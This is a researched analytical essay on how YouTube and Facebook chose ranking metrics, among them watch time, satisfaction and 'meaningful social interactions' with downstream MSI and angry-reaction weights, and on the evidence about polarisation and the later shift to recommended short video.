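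YouTube's figures show a large fall in borderline viewing, but they cover only viewing that came from recommendations. *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (June 2019) reported that views from recommendations had fallen by over 50% in the United States. In December, after more than 30 changes, YouTube reported that watch time had fallen by an average of 70% between January and a four-week period in September and October. The 70% covers only recommendations of channels people didn't subscribe to, so it doesn't mean that Americans watched 70% less borderline video. YouTube also used its own classification to decide what was borderline, and didn't publish a control group or the initial number of hours watched. The figures are good evidence that YouTube could sharply reduce how often its system recommended a category it had chosen to demote, but weaker evidence about how much people watched overall.

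YouTube later set a target of keeping recommendation-driven views of borderline content below 0.5% of all views. If those views were of average length, 0.5% of a billion hours of daily viewing would be five million hours a day.

It is also unclear whether the company gave anything up. YouTube says that most viewers don't want borderline recommendations and that many advertisers refuse to appear beside such videos, so each one watched is a lost chance to earn money. As evidence, it cites its earlier demotion of tabloid videos, after which watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. That account omits the initial fall in watch time. If YouTube is right about the economics, the 2019 change shows that leaders could override the ranking system, but it is little evidence of whether they would have done so at a lasting cost.

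### Several objectives in one score

Ranking videos by both watch time and satisfaction requires deciding how much weight to give each. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described how YouTube then did this for the suggestions beside a video. A single neural network predicted "engagement" behaviours, such as clicks and viewing time, and "satisfaction" behaviours, such as likes, star ratings and dismissals.

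Predictions that have little in common can interfere with each other when they share a network. The engineers therefore divided part of it into smaller networks, called experts, and let each prediction learn its own mixture of them. They tested the design on live users against a small network without experts. With eight experts, time spent on recommended videos rose by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%. A network without experts that needed as much computation as the eight-expert design gained only 0.1% and 1.89%. Better prediction could therefore raise engagement and satisfaction together.

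The choice came when the system combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication", with weights that staff tuned by hand. A common form of this raises each prediction to a power and multiplies the results:

score = (predicted engagement)^a × (predicted satisfaction)^b

The effect of adding satisfaction to the formula depends on how engineers set the weights. In an invented example with predictions scaled from 0 to 1, one video scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for satisfaction, and another scores 0.5 for both. Adding the predictions gives each video 1.0. Multiplying them with both weights set to 1 gives the first video 0.09 and the second 0.25, because a low value for either prediction lowers the whole score. If engineers raise the engagement weight a to 3, the scores become about 0.073 and 0.063, and the engaging but unsatisfying video ranks higher.

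By 2024 YouTube had handed much of this work to another model. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a small neural network, with roughly ten thousand parameters, that turns the predictions into a score. It replaced a hand-designed formula whose settings a search program had tuned. YouTube first used it for suggestions beside videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. Its main objective is viewers' satisfaction with what they watch, added up over time. The other objectives are constraints, so the system tries to

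maximise satisfaction, subject to each other objective staying above a set minimum

The constraints work like guardrail metrics inside the ranking system. Wu and colleagues don't name the constraints, but if they include a minimum amount of watch time, satisfaction is the main objective only once YouTube has met that minimum.

The method assumes that a viewer looks down the list and, at each video, clicks, leaves the list or moves on to the next. For a single objective, the best order comes from ranking every video by

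score = P(click) ÷ [P(click) + P(leave)] × lift

where lift is the future satisfaction expected if the viewer clicks, minus the amount expected if the viewer leaves. Someone who leaves the list may return through search or the home page, so leaving isn't worth zero. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 4. It scores 0.5 × 4 = 2. A second has a 6% chance of a click, a 2% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 3, and scores 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. The second goes first, despite fewer clicks and a smaller benefit from each, because more viewers will still be there to see the next suggestion.

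Wu and colleagues then tested a version of the system that assigned no value to leaving. Satisfaction from the suggestions beside videos rose by 0.2%, so a team judged only on those suggestions would have launched it, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%.

They also found that the balance between objectives could shift even when their weights stayed fixed. Under the old method, a change to the model's design moved one secondary objective by 13.15%. When YouTube adjusted the weights automatically to respect the constraints, the same change moved it by 1.46%. Under the old method, then, an engineer working on something else could have noticeably altered the company's priorities. The new method gives managers firmer control over those trade-offs. It is less clear whether the method serves viewers in the long run, because the tests of "long-term" satisfaction lasted only about a week.

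### Recommendations from a language model

By October 2025, YouTube was also using a language model to select candidate videos, though other models still ranked them. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), which Goodrow co-wrote, describes how the team adapted Google's Gemini for this job.

An ordinary language model predicts the next piece of a word. To make it recommend videos, the engineers gave each video a short sequence of codes based on its images, sound and text. The first code carries the most information, and later ones add detail. Videos that people often watch together get similar codes. The engineers trained Gemini further on an equal mix of viewing histories and video descriptions, until it could relate the codes to ordinary language. Given roughly the last hundred videos a person watched, along with other details, it generates the codes of videos to suggest. More than 95%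 of the codes it generates match a real video.

The model suggested a much wider range of videos than YouTube's best existing selection method. Covering 95% of the times its suggestions appeared on screen takes 2.6 times as many different long videos and over 13 times as many Shorts. That should help creators with small audiences, if the ranking stage keeps their videos near the top.

The results for long videos also show how far YouTube had moved from its logic of 2012. People watched the language model's suggestions for 0.72 times as long per view, but they watched a larger share of each video, which suggests that the videos were shorter. They also clicked 1.42 times as often. Multiplying 0.72 by 1.42 gives about 1.02, so watch time per impression, which YouTube's engineers had used for ranking in 2016, was almost unchanged. YouTube could accept shorter viewing per click without losing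 many minutes, but the figures don't show whether it would have accepted a real loss of watch time.

He and colleagues tested the system by adding its suggestions to the existing pool and comparing the result with a pool that had the same number of extra suggestions from the old method.

| Change | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged users | +0.07% | +0.28% |
| Click rate on the panel | +0.76% | +4.96% |
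| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

For long videos, views rose much more than satisfaction did. The model learns from videos that people clicked, and engineers use a handcrafted reward to choose which of those clicks to train on. A language model can recognise a video's subject far better than older systems could, but it is still trained to find videos that someone will click and that meet YouTube's definition of worthwhile.

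### The dispute over radicalisation

According to the rabbit-hole hypothesis, optimizing for watch time led YouTube to draw people step by step into political extremism. This is hard to test because most of the good data date from after the 2019 change.

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, tracked users through more than 72 million public comments on some 330,000 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into mainstream media, the "Intellectual Dark Web" of contrarian commentators, the "alt-lite" and the white-nationalist "alt-right". Many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on milder channels, and the audiences increasingly overlapped. This is evidence of movement toward the extreme over years that include the watch-time period, but it doesn't show that recommendations caused the movement, since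 a commenter might have arrived through a friend, a search or another site. The researchers also gathered more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019, after YouTube's change had begun. They could easily reach the alt-lite from the Intellectual Dark Web, but they could reach the alt-right only through recommended channels, not recommended videos.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans, which can show how people arrive at a video. The records run from January 2016 to December 2019, so most of them predate the borderline change. Far-right viewers were a small and stable share of the news audience, but viewing of "anti-woke" channels grew steadily. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused far-right viewing, which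 tended to match what the same people read elsewhere on the web. The study is the strongest evidence against the broad rabbit-hole hypothesis because it covers the last year of the billion-hour campaign. It can't exclude effects on a small number of people, and it begins four years after the move to watch time, when audiences and producers had already adapted.

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues surveyed 1,181 Americans and used a browser extension in the second half of 2020 to record what YouTube recommended to them as well as what they watched. A small group, mostly people who had already expressed high levels of racial or gender resentment, accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels. They commonly subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Non-subscribers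 rarely saw or followed recommendations for these channels. These results would be expected if the 2019 change worked as YouTube claimed, but also if rabbit holes had always been rare.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's. Each bot first replayed a real person's viewing history. Some bots then kept following that person's actual choices, while others used a fixed rule to choose only from the recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than those that followed the person's choices, especially when they began with the histories of heavy partisan viewers. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside them lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos,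 though the home page changed more slowly. The researchers limit their conclusion to the system since the 2019 changes.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, directly tested how recommendations affect opinions. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used a site built to resemble YouTube, with real videos and recommendations that the researchers had made either balanced or politically slanted. Slanted recommendations had little effect on people's views about policy. Because the experiments were short, they are much stronger evidence against sudden changes in opinion than against slow drift over years.

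YouTube says recent research has concluded that its recommendations don't steer viewers toward extreme content. That is a fair reading of the research for the period after 2019. But for 2012 to 2015, when YouTube had added the fewest corrections to watch time, none of these studies can separate what the recommender did from what viewers were looking for. They also don't measure the recommender's effect on producers, who may have made more partisan commentary because long viewing by loyal audiences paid well.

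### What the unsealed documents add

Lawsuits over young people's use of social media have since made internal records public. A consolidated case in federal court in northern California has more than 10,000 plaintiffs, and is separate from the Los Angeles trial in which Goodrow testified. Independent en Español, in *Correo interno de YouTube sugiere que la plataforma buscaba generar “adicción”*, reports on an unsealed 2012 email in which an unnamed employee wrote that the goal of a planned app was viewer addiction rather than viewership. When lawyers questioned John Harding, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, about the email under oath in 2025, he said that the notes concerned an app for making videos, so the line about viewers made no sense, and that he wasn't sure the app had ever launched. The email is weak evidence of how YouTube ranked videos, since it contains one odd remark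 about an obscure app.

A 2019 presentation would bear more directly on the choice of metric. It reportedly found that YouTube's daily-use goal didn't align with users' digital well-being. If that description is accurate, some employees saw that a company goal conflicted with users' interests in the same year that YouTube was publicizing its new emphasis on responsibility. A second-hand summary doesn't establish who wrote the presentation, which executives saw it or whether they changed the goal.

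Responding to the unsealed excerpts in general, a Google spokesperson said that they were cherry-picked and a decade old, that they misrepresented responsible product design, and that they really showed teams identifying problems early, Independent en Español reports. The description "a decade old" fits the 2012 email much better than the 2019 presentation. The claim about identifying problems could well be true of the presentation, but it leaves open what YouTube's leaders did about the daily-use goal after their staff questioned it.

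## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" change of 2018

YouTube tried to repair watch time by counting only the time that viewers valued. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced what sounded like a bigger change. Fortune (2018) reported that he told his product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and to help people have more "meaningful social interactions". Facebook turned the phrase into a metric, MSI, which is a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments, reshares and messages. It made MSI the goal of the News Feed, the scrolling page of posts that people see when they open the site.

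Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. She had worked on the company's Civic Integrity team, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues). Her collection therefore probably contains more concerns about politics than evidence about family photographs, which may well have benefited from MSI.

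### A public motive and an internal one

Zuckerberg justified the change by citing research on well-being. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017), posted a month earlier, argued that health and happiness depend heavily on relationships and that the site should strengthen them. On this view, passively watching video was worse for people than talking to friends. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, predicting that time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement would fall. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, warned publishers and brands in *News Feed FYI* (2018) that people would see less public content, including news and video.

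Facebook's staff had another reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer original posts about their own lives. Internal documents described in Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* show that employees feared users might eventually leave altogether. Facebook never established why the numbers fell. A data scientist recalled in 2020 that the teams had concluded only that the growing amount of video and other professional content among friends' posts was probably part of the problem.

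The two motives are compatible. One employee gave both in a training video, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The motives diverge when a post makes people argue. A quarrel under a news story adds comments, which helps with the internal problem, but it's unlikely to bring anyone closer to their friends. Facebook's treatment of such posts is therefore better evidence of its priorities than the announcement.

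On January 31, Zuckerberg said that changes to Facebook had reduced time on the site by about 50 million hours a day. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reported that the company presented this as a sign that its strategy was working. The drop was not an effect of MSI, though, because it came in the last quarter of 2017, before MSI launched, when Facebook showed people fewer videos, according to Inverse. It does show that Zuckerberg would accept less viewing, but the loss was modest for a site with more than two billion members, at under a minute and a half per member per day. *Facebook Aims to Soothe Wall Street Over News Feed Changes* described a call on which he told analysts that less viewing needn't cost the company money, because people are willing to see advertisements to experience something they care about.

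### How Facebook put a number on meaning

The News Feed team chose its new goal in November 2017 and had a formula by the end of December. CNN's Rachel Metz, who reconstructed the work from internal notes, reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the team had little more than a month to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment.

The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded to them than about how. Many put little value on having a post reshared, because they saw a reshare as between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. The team also studied experiments in which Facebook gave some people a few more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how many extra posts those people then wrote.

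That second method brought the internal motive into the formula, since a comment could earn a high weight either because people valued it or because it made them post more. The team used evidence of both kinds but didn't ask people about the content of the posts or comments, at least in the note that Metz saw. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited for something so hard to reduce to a metric. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had done a significant amount of research and had tested three versions on some users before the launch. She also denied that MSI was a "sea change", since the ranking system had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

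For the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, as was a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Reports differ on replies to event invitations. Metz gives 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 or 30, depending on the kind of reply. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two users were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

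"Significant" meant that the text had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, or that a message or share included a photo or video. Going by word count, an insult such as "You are a complete idiot" would qualify, but "Congratulations to you both" would be one word too short.

Suppose one post is a photo of a new baby, which many friends like, and another is an article about immigration, which friends argue over. Assume for now that interactions between friends count in full.

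| Interaction | Points each | Baby photo | Immigration article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 300 (300 points) | 30 (30 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 20 (100 points) | 40 (200 points) |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 10 (50 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 (120 points) | 60 (1,800 points) |
| Total | | 324 (520 points) | 140 (2,080 points) |

The article draws fewer than half as many interactions as the photo but four times as many points, nearly all of them from comments. The multipliers for closeness don't reverse the order. Even if everyone arguing over the article had been a stranger, it would have earned 0.3 × 2,080 = 624 points, more than the photo earned from friends.

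The example leaves out short comments, which a baby photo attracts in large numbers, because Metz's account of the launch weights doesn't cover them. By 2020 Facebook counted even a one-character comment as 15 likes. At that rate the photo would need 104 short comments to match the article's score among friends, and some baby photos would get that many. The formula favoured any post that made people type, which arguments reliably do but other posts can do too.

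Other research suggests that the points only loosely matched the word "meaningful". For *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or tangible impact. A word count can't detect such an impact, although someone who writes a long comment to a friend is presumably more likely to have experienced one than someone who taps a button.

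### Measuring success and ranking posts

Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a system for measuring success. Used this way, MSI is a goal metric based on interactions that have already happened.

Mosseri explained in January 2018 that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and show those higher. If the ranking used the launch weights, a 10% chance of a like would add 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 to a post's score, and a 1% chance of a significant comment would add 0.01 × 30 = 0.3, three times as much.

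The weights in the ranking formula were probably close to the points in the metric, since the ranking system had valued an emoji reaction at five likes since 2017. Merrill and Oremus (2021) describe many other parts of the formula in their Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook gave live video a weight of up to 600 because it wanted people to adopt it. It also lowered the scores of posts that its software classified as harmful. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even when Facebook halved their scores as a penalty.

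Changing the ranking formula may not fix the system if the metric used to judge changes stays the same. Suppose engineers find that ranking posts by predicted comments promotes quarrels, so they reduce the weight of those predictions in the formula. If managers still judge changes by MSI, which gives a long comment 30 points, the fix will probably count as a loss.

The term that caused the most trouble inside Facebook was "downstream MSI". It raised a post's rank for one user if the system expected other people to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In simplified form,

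score = points expected from this user + (chance that this user reshares × points expected further down the chain)

Facebook has not published the actual formula, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the system predicts that a user will generate 1 point by responding to a friend's holiday photo and 0.4 points by responding to a partisan article. Without the downstream term, the photo ranks first. Now suppose she has a 0.1% chance of resharing the photo, which would generate 50 points downstream, and a 2% chance of resharing the article, which would generate 100. The photo's score becomes 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, and the article's becomes 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. The article now ranks first, mainly because the system predicts arguments among people she may not know.

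This was far from Zuckerberg's stated purpose. A reshare is social in that it comes from a friend, but the original author may be a stranger who is good at provoking people. The downstream term suited the internal purpose better, since each reshare gave more people something to comment on.

### Use of the site, and what users thought of it

Tests in August 2018 suggested that MSI was working for Facebook's business. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the site had fallen, as Zuckerberg had forecast, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved.

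Metz reported a different effect on time, citing a November 2019 research note that looked back on 2018. According to the note, MSI had increased likes and comments, daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. Both findings could be true if time in the News Feed rose while time elsewhere on Facebook fell, or if the effect changed after August, but neither reporter's account establishes whether either happened. If the later note is right, Facebook gave up less than Zuckerberg had led people to expect.

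The gains were uneven. In April 2018, Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used its Android app each day. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. Early in 2019, the ranking team concluded that raising MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits and that better ranking of public content would do more. This was an early sign of the company's later move to recommended video.

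Users' opinions were also mixed. Data scientists surveyed people repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had become worse. Facebook also found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances and that users found them more meaningful, so favouring close friends seems to have worked. But according to the documents that Hagey and Horwitz read, the effects of the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

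The original problem may also have been impossible to fix by changing the ranking weights. In a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", an employee argued that ranking itself discouraged personal posts. A good ranking system hides posts from friends who don't interest the user, so people have little reason not to add more friends. They then collect hundreds of slight acquaintances, and "friend" comes to mean someone who might one day share something interesting. The employee acknowledged that people used Facebook less as soon as it switched ranking off, and colleagues disputed the argument, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin recount in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Facebook adopted a different explanation, that video had pushed out posts from friends. If the employee was right, rewarding comments couldn't restore the small, trusted audience people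 had once written for.

### Complaints from publishers and parties

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the "meaningful social interactions" change rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 remarks that nearly every white person had supposedly made. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or quarrelling among themselves about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

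Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. BuzzFeed had built its business on Facebook traffic, and its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. Over the same period ABC News lost 12%, Breitbart 46% and Topix, a site known for local forums, 53%, according to figures from the data firm Comscore cited by Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook had said it would show people less public content, so some loss was expected. The figures don't isolate the effect of MSI, since publishers could have lost readers for other reasons.

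In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found some support for part of his complaint. BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks on Facebook, as did links from 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and an upsetting event can attract both clicks and angry comments however posts are ranked. But the researcher concluded that Facebook's financial incentives conflicted with its mission, and that some publishers would pursue profit even if it harmed their readers.

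Political parties gave the most specific evidence that producers changed what they made. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what European parties had told the company. The social media managers of one Polish party estimated that their posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and they explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents were the most effective posts and said they felt trapped. Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

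The 80% figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own conduct. Facebook's researchers didn't publish a count of the party's posts, and a party that campaigns nastily has a motive to blame Facebook's software. But the parties were admitting something unflattering, and several in different countries gave similar accounts. They also knew their own decisions better than any outside analyst could. Their testimony is good evidence that they believed Facebook rewarded attacks and acted on that belief, but weaker evidence of how much the reward had actually changed.

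The Spanish complaints are often cited alongside a less trustworthy figure. Constella Intelligence, a company that sells protection against online threats, found that insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months. The count started before MSI existed, after the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, and that constitutional crisis is an obvious possible cause of the insults.

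American conservatives had the opposite complaint. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that political videos began to do worse in mid-2017 and that Facebook used the word "healthy" as cover for reducing the spread of conservative material.

### What outsiders could measure

Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, counted comments, shares and reactions on the pages of more than a thousand local American parties. They used a changepoint model, which finds the date when a series most clearly shifts, and found that local Republican parties began to get far more interactions than local Democratic ones near the end of 2018. Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022) reports that people shared Republican posts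 1,684,586 times in the first half of 2019, twice as often as Democratic ones, even though the Democrats posted more.

The researchers found no similar jump on Twitter, which counts against explanations that would affect both sites, such as a general rise in Republican enthusiasm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the finding implausible. It said that MSI had reduced public content, including posts from political parties, and that the trend seemed to fit a divisive election cycle, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). The reduction doesn't rule out the finding, because Facebook could have cut party content overall while giving a larger share of what remained to the most provocative pages. Meta's point about the election is stronger. The shift came many months after the January launch and close to the midterms,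 and the two sites have different users, so an election effect might not appear on both. Reuning himself said that nobody could establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) used data that Facebook had released to researchers on how Americans engaged with links to 1,231 news sites between 2017 and 2020. Twice in that period, the gap between the news that liberals and conservatives engaged with widened and the average quality of the sources fell. Engagement rose during the first shift and fell during the second, so higher engagement alone doesn't explain the wider gap. The researchers link the shifts to two major News Feed updates because of their timing, but Facebook rarely disclosed exactly when or how it made changes.

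Both studies rely on counts of likes, shares and comments, which reflect both what Facebook showed people and how they responded. A page can gain interactions because the ranking system favours it, because the people running it have learned to write angrier posts, or because its followers have become angrier. The studies can show that the pattern changed and when, but an outsider would need something like Facebook's own experiments to attribute the change to MSI.

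Facebook's public defence mostly addressed the larger charge that it had caused polarization. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff in autumn 2021, argued that polarization in the United States began decades before social media and that polarization had fallen in some countries where many people used such sites. It said that everyone has a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, and that a feed with more posts from friends and family will include more of his. Facebook also pointed out that polarizing material circulates on messaging apps that have no ranking.

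These are sound arguments against blaming MSI for the state of American politics, but Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the formula gave publishers and parties a reason to post more sensational and negative things on Facebook. How long Americans have been polarized has little bearing on that claim, and the rogue uncle argument doesn't explain why a Polish party would change its posts. The memo's figure for hate speech, about 0.05% of content by Facebook's measure of prevalence, doesn't refute the claim either, since harsh attacks on an opponent usually aren't hate speech.

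### Attempts to limit reshares

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. He wrote that such posts could spread harmful falsehoods before Facebook caught them, and that political operatives and publishers were telling the company they relied more on negativity because the ranking now favoured reshares. The proposal fit the public aim of the "meaningful social interactions" change because it would not have limited friends' own posts.

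Other staff then focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing its role for civic and health information also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in the spring of 2020. Outsiders lacked this kind of internal experiment. It supports the claim that downstream MSI had contributed to the spread of false content, though it doesn't show how much of the rise in angry politics downstream MSI had caused.

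The repair depended on software to recognise civic and health posts, which often failed outside the richest markets. In the internal note *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook staff working on countries at risk of violence wrote that the civic classifier had poor coverage in many of them. They planned to remove the downstream term there for all content, which would avoid the need to identify a post's subject. They would also test slowing down posts that were spreading quickly, and showing posts less often once people had reshared them at least twice. The month-long experiment would cover 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries, with a quarter of those users as a control group. The staff preferred rules that ignored content partly because they thought such rules were easier to defend than judgements about individual posts. They also listed MSI among the "core growth metrics"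 the experiment would track.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took several proposals to Zuckerberg. One would have extended the removal of the downstream boost beyond civic and health posts and the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where Facebook was already making changes. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues afterwards. She said he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

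Stepanov's note is a summary by someone whose proposal had just failed, and it doesn't record how large a loss of MSI Zuckerberg would have called material. Zuckerberg also didn't reject every repair, since Facebook had made or was making the change for civic and health content. Even so, the meeting is the clearest known case of Facebook using MSI to decide what to do about the metric's own side effects. Zuckerberg had introduced MSI as a way to improve people's lives. By 2020 he was requiring that a proposal to reduce false and divisive content not materially lower it. He knew by then what the proposal was for, so the wider use of the downstream term after that meeting is hard to describe as an accident.

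A year later, Facebook (2021) told senators in written answers that it didn't work this way. It described performance reviews as a holistic process that didn't depend on any single goal, and said it wouldn't consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. This may accurately describe how managers rated staff, but it doesn't cover the decision Stepanov described, which was whether to launch a change that would reduce problematic content but also lower engagement somewhat.

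### The price of an angry face

Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in several steps over about three years. In 2017 it had counted each of the five new emoji reactions as five likes, on the theory that choosing one took more effort and showed more feeling. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook told the press at the time that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Staff suspected early that the weights might favour spam and clickbait. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click the angry face to show dislike, although the click would have caused the ranking system to show more posts of the same kind.

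| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

The first two cuts applied to every emotion equally. During 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on false or toxic posts about politics and health. In April, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. In July, staff began circulating proposals to give several types of reaction the same weight as a like, or no weight. Managers blocked the wider version at the last minute because they were wary of ranking some emotions above others, and a second attempt later that year also failed. One serious objection came from an employee who pointed out that protests against corrupt governments may depend on posts that make people angry.

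In 2020, further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. This gave Facebook a reason to lower the reaction's weight in ranking without taking a view on politics. The final choice was between counting an angry reaction as zero and counting it as half a like, and staff asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

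Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and their activity on Facebook didn't change, according to company documents that Merrill and Oremus read. So the trade-off that managers had reason to fear didn't appear in this case. But the result doesn't prove that Facebook could have removed downstream MSI with as little loss of engagement. Metz describes the September change as changing the MSI metric itself to capture more useful interactions, and it also excluded deleted and one-character comments. Once angry reactions earned no points, losing some of them couldn't lower the score managers used to judge the change.

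The angry face has received more attention than its effect on the totals justifies. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline singled out anger when Facebook had given all the new reactions the same weight. The 2020 figures support this objection. People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, angry reactions would have produced about 2 billion points a week, against 55 billion from love. Anger mattered because it was concentrated on the worst posts. But on posts that people argued over, the 30 points for a long comment probably added more to the score than angry reactions did, as in the immigration article example.

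Facebook's spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that the company was still working out which content created negative experiences so that it could show less of it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent and that Facebook had an integrity team for that reason. He described the problem fairly, but by 2019 the integrity team had found the exploit and proposed remedies, and others in the company had rejected several of them.

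### Less weight on comments for politics

In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. The tests were part of a wider effort, prompted by user surveys, to reduce politics in the News Feed. That effort followed criticism of the company over the use of its site by people who organised protests against the 2020 election result, some of whom rioted at the Capitol on January 6. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits. Peretti had told the company something similar nearly three years earlier. The expanded tests went further toward Stepanov's proposal than Zuckerberg had been willing to go in 2020.

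By 2020, outside researchers couldn't easily test how much difference the 2018 formula had made, because publishers and parties had begun adapting to it almost three years earlier. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms in 2020* (2023) describes experiments that Meta ran with academics around that year's election, which changed some users' feeds only after this adaptation was under way.

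In 2021 Facebook gave comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts, where rewarding them had embarrassed the company, but it announced no such change for other posts. Later changes gave news and civic content less prominence and reduced the visibility of news between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). Policymakers, journalists and scholars who had worried about angry news on Facebook now objected to the loss of news, because people who see less of it tend to know less and hold more false beliefs, and because publishers that had never relied on outrage could lose their audiences along with those that had.

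## Facebook and Instagram: from friends' posts to recommended video

In January 2018, Facebook promised to show people more from their friends. The company then added Reels, short videos by people the user doesn't follow, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends.

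These figures come from internal Meta records that became evidence in an antitrust case. The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in 2020, arguing that the company had a monopoly on apps for keeping up with friends and had protected that monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta won in November 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) is the fullest public account of how the Facebook and Instagram feeds changed. The case depended on whether people still used the two apps mainly to follow friends, so both sides had to explain what had happened to friends' posts.

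Meta calls posts from accounts a user has friended or followed "connected content", and posts from other accounts "unconnected content". Connected content includes more than friends' posts, since people also follow celebrities, shops and newspapers.

### How TikTok's For You feed chooses videos

TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, built its app around unconnected content. Facebook's recommender had ranked posts from a user's friends. TikTok's For You feed draws on videos from the whole app and uses the user's past activity to pick the one it predicts they will most want to see next. The court found that people spend more than 70% of their TikTok time in this feed.

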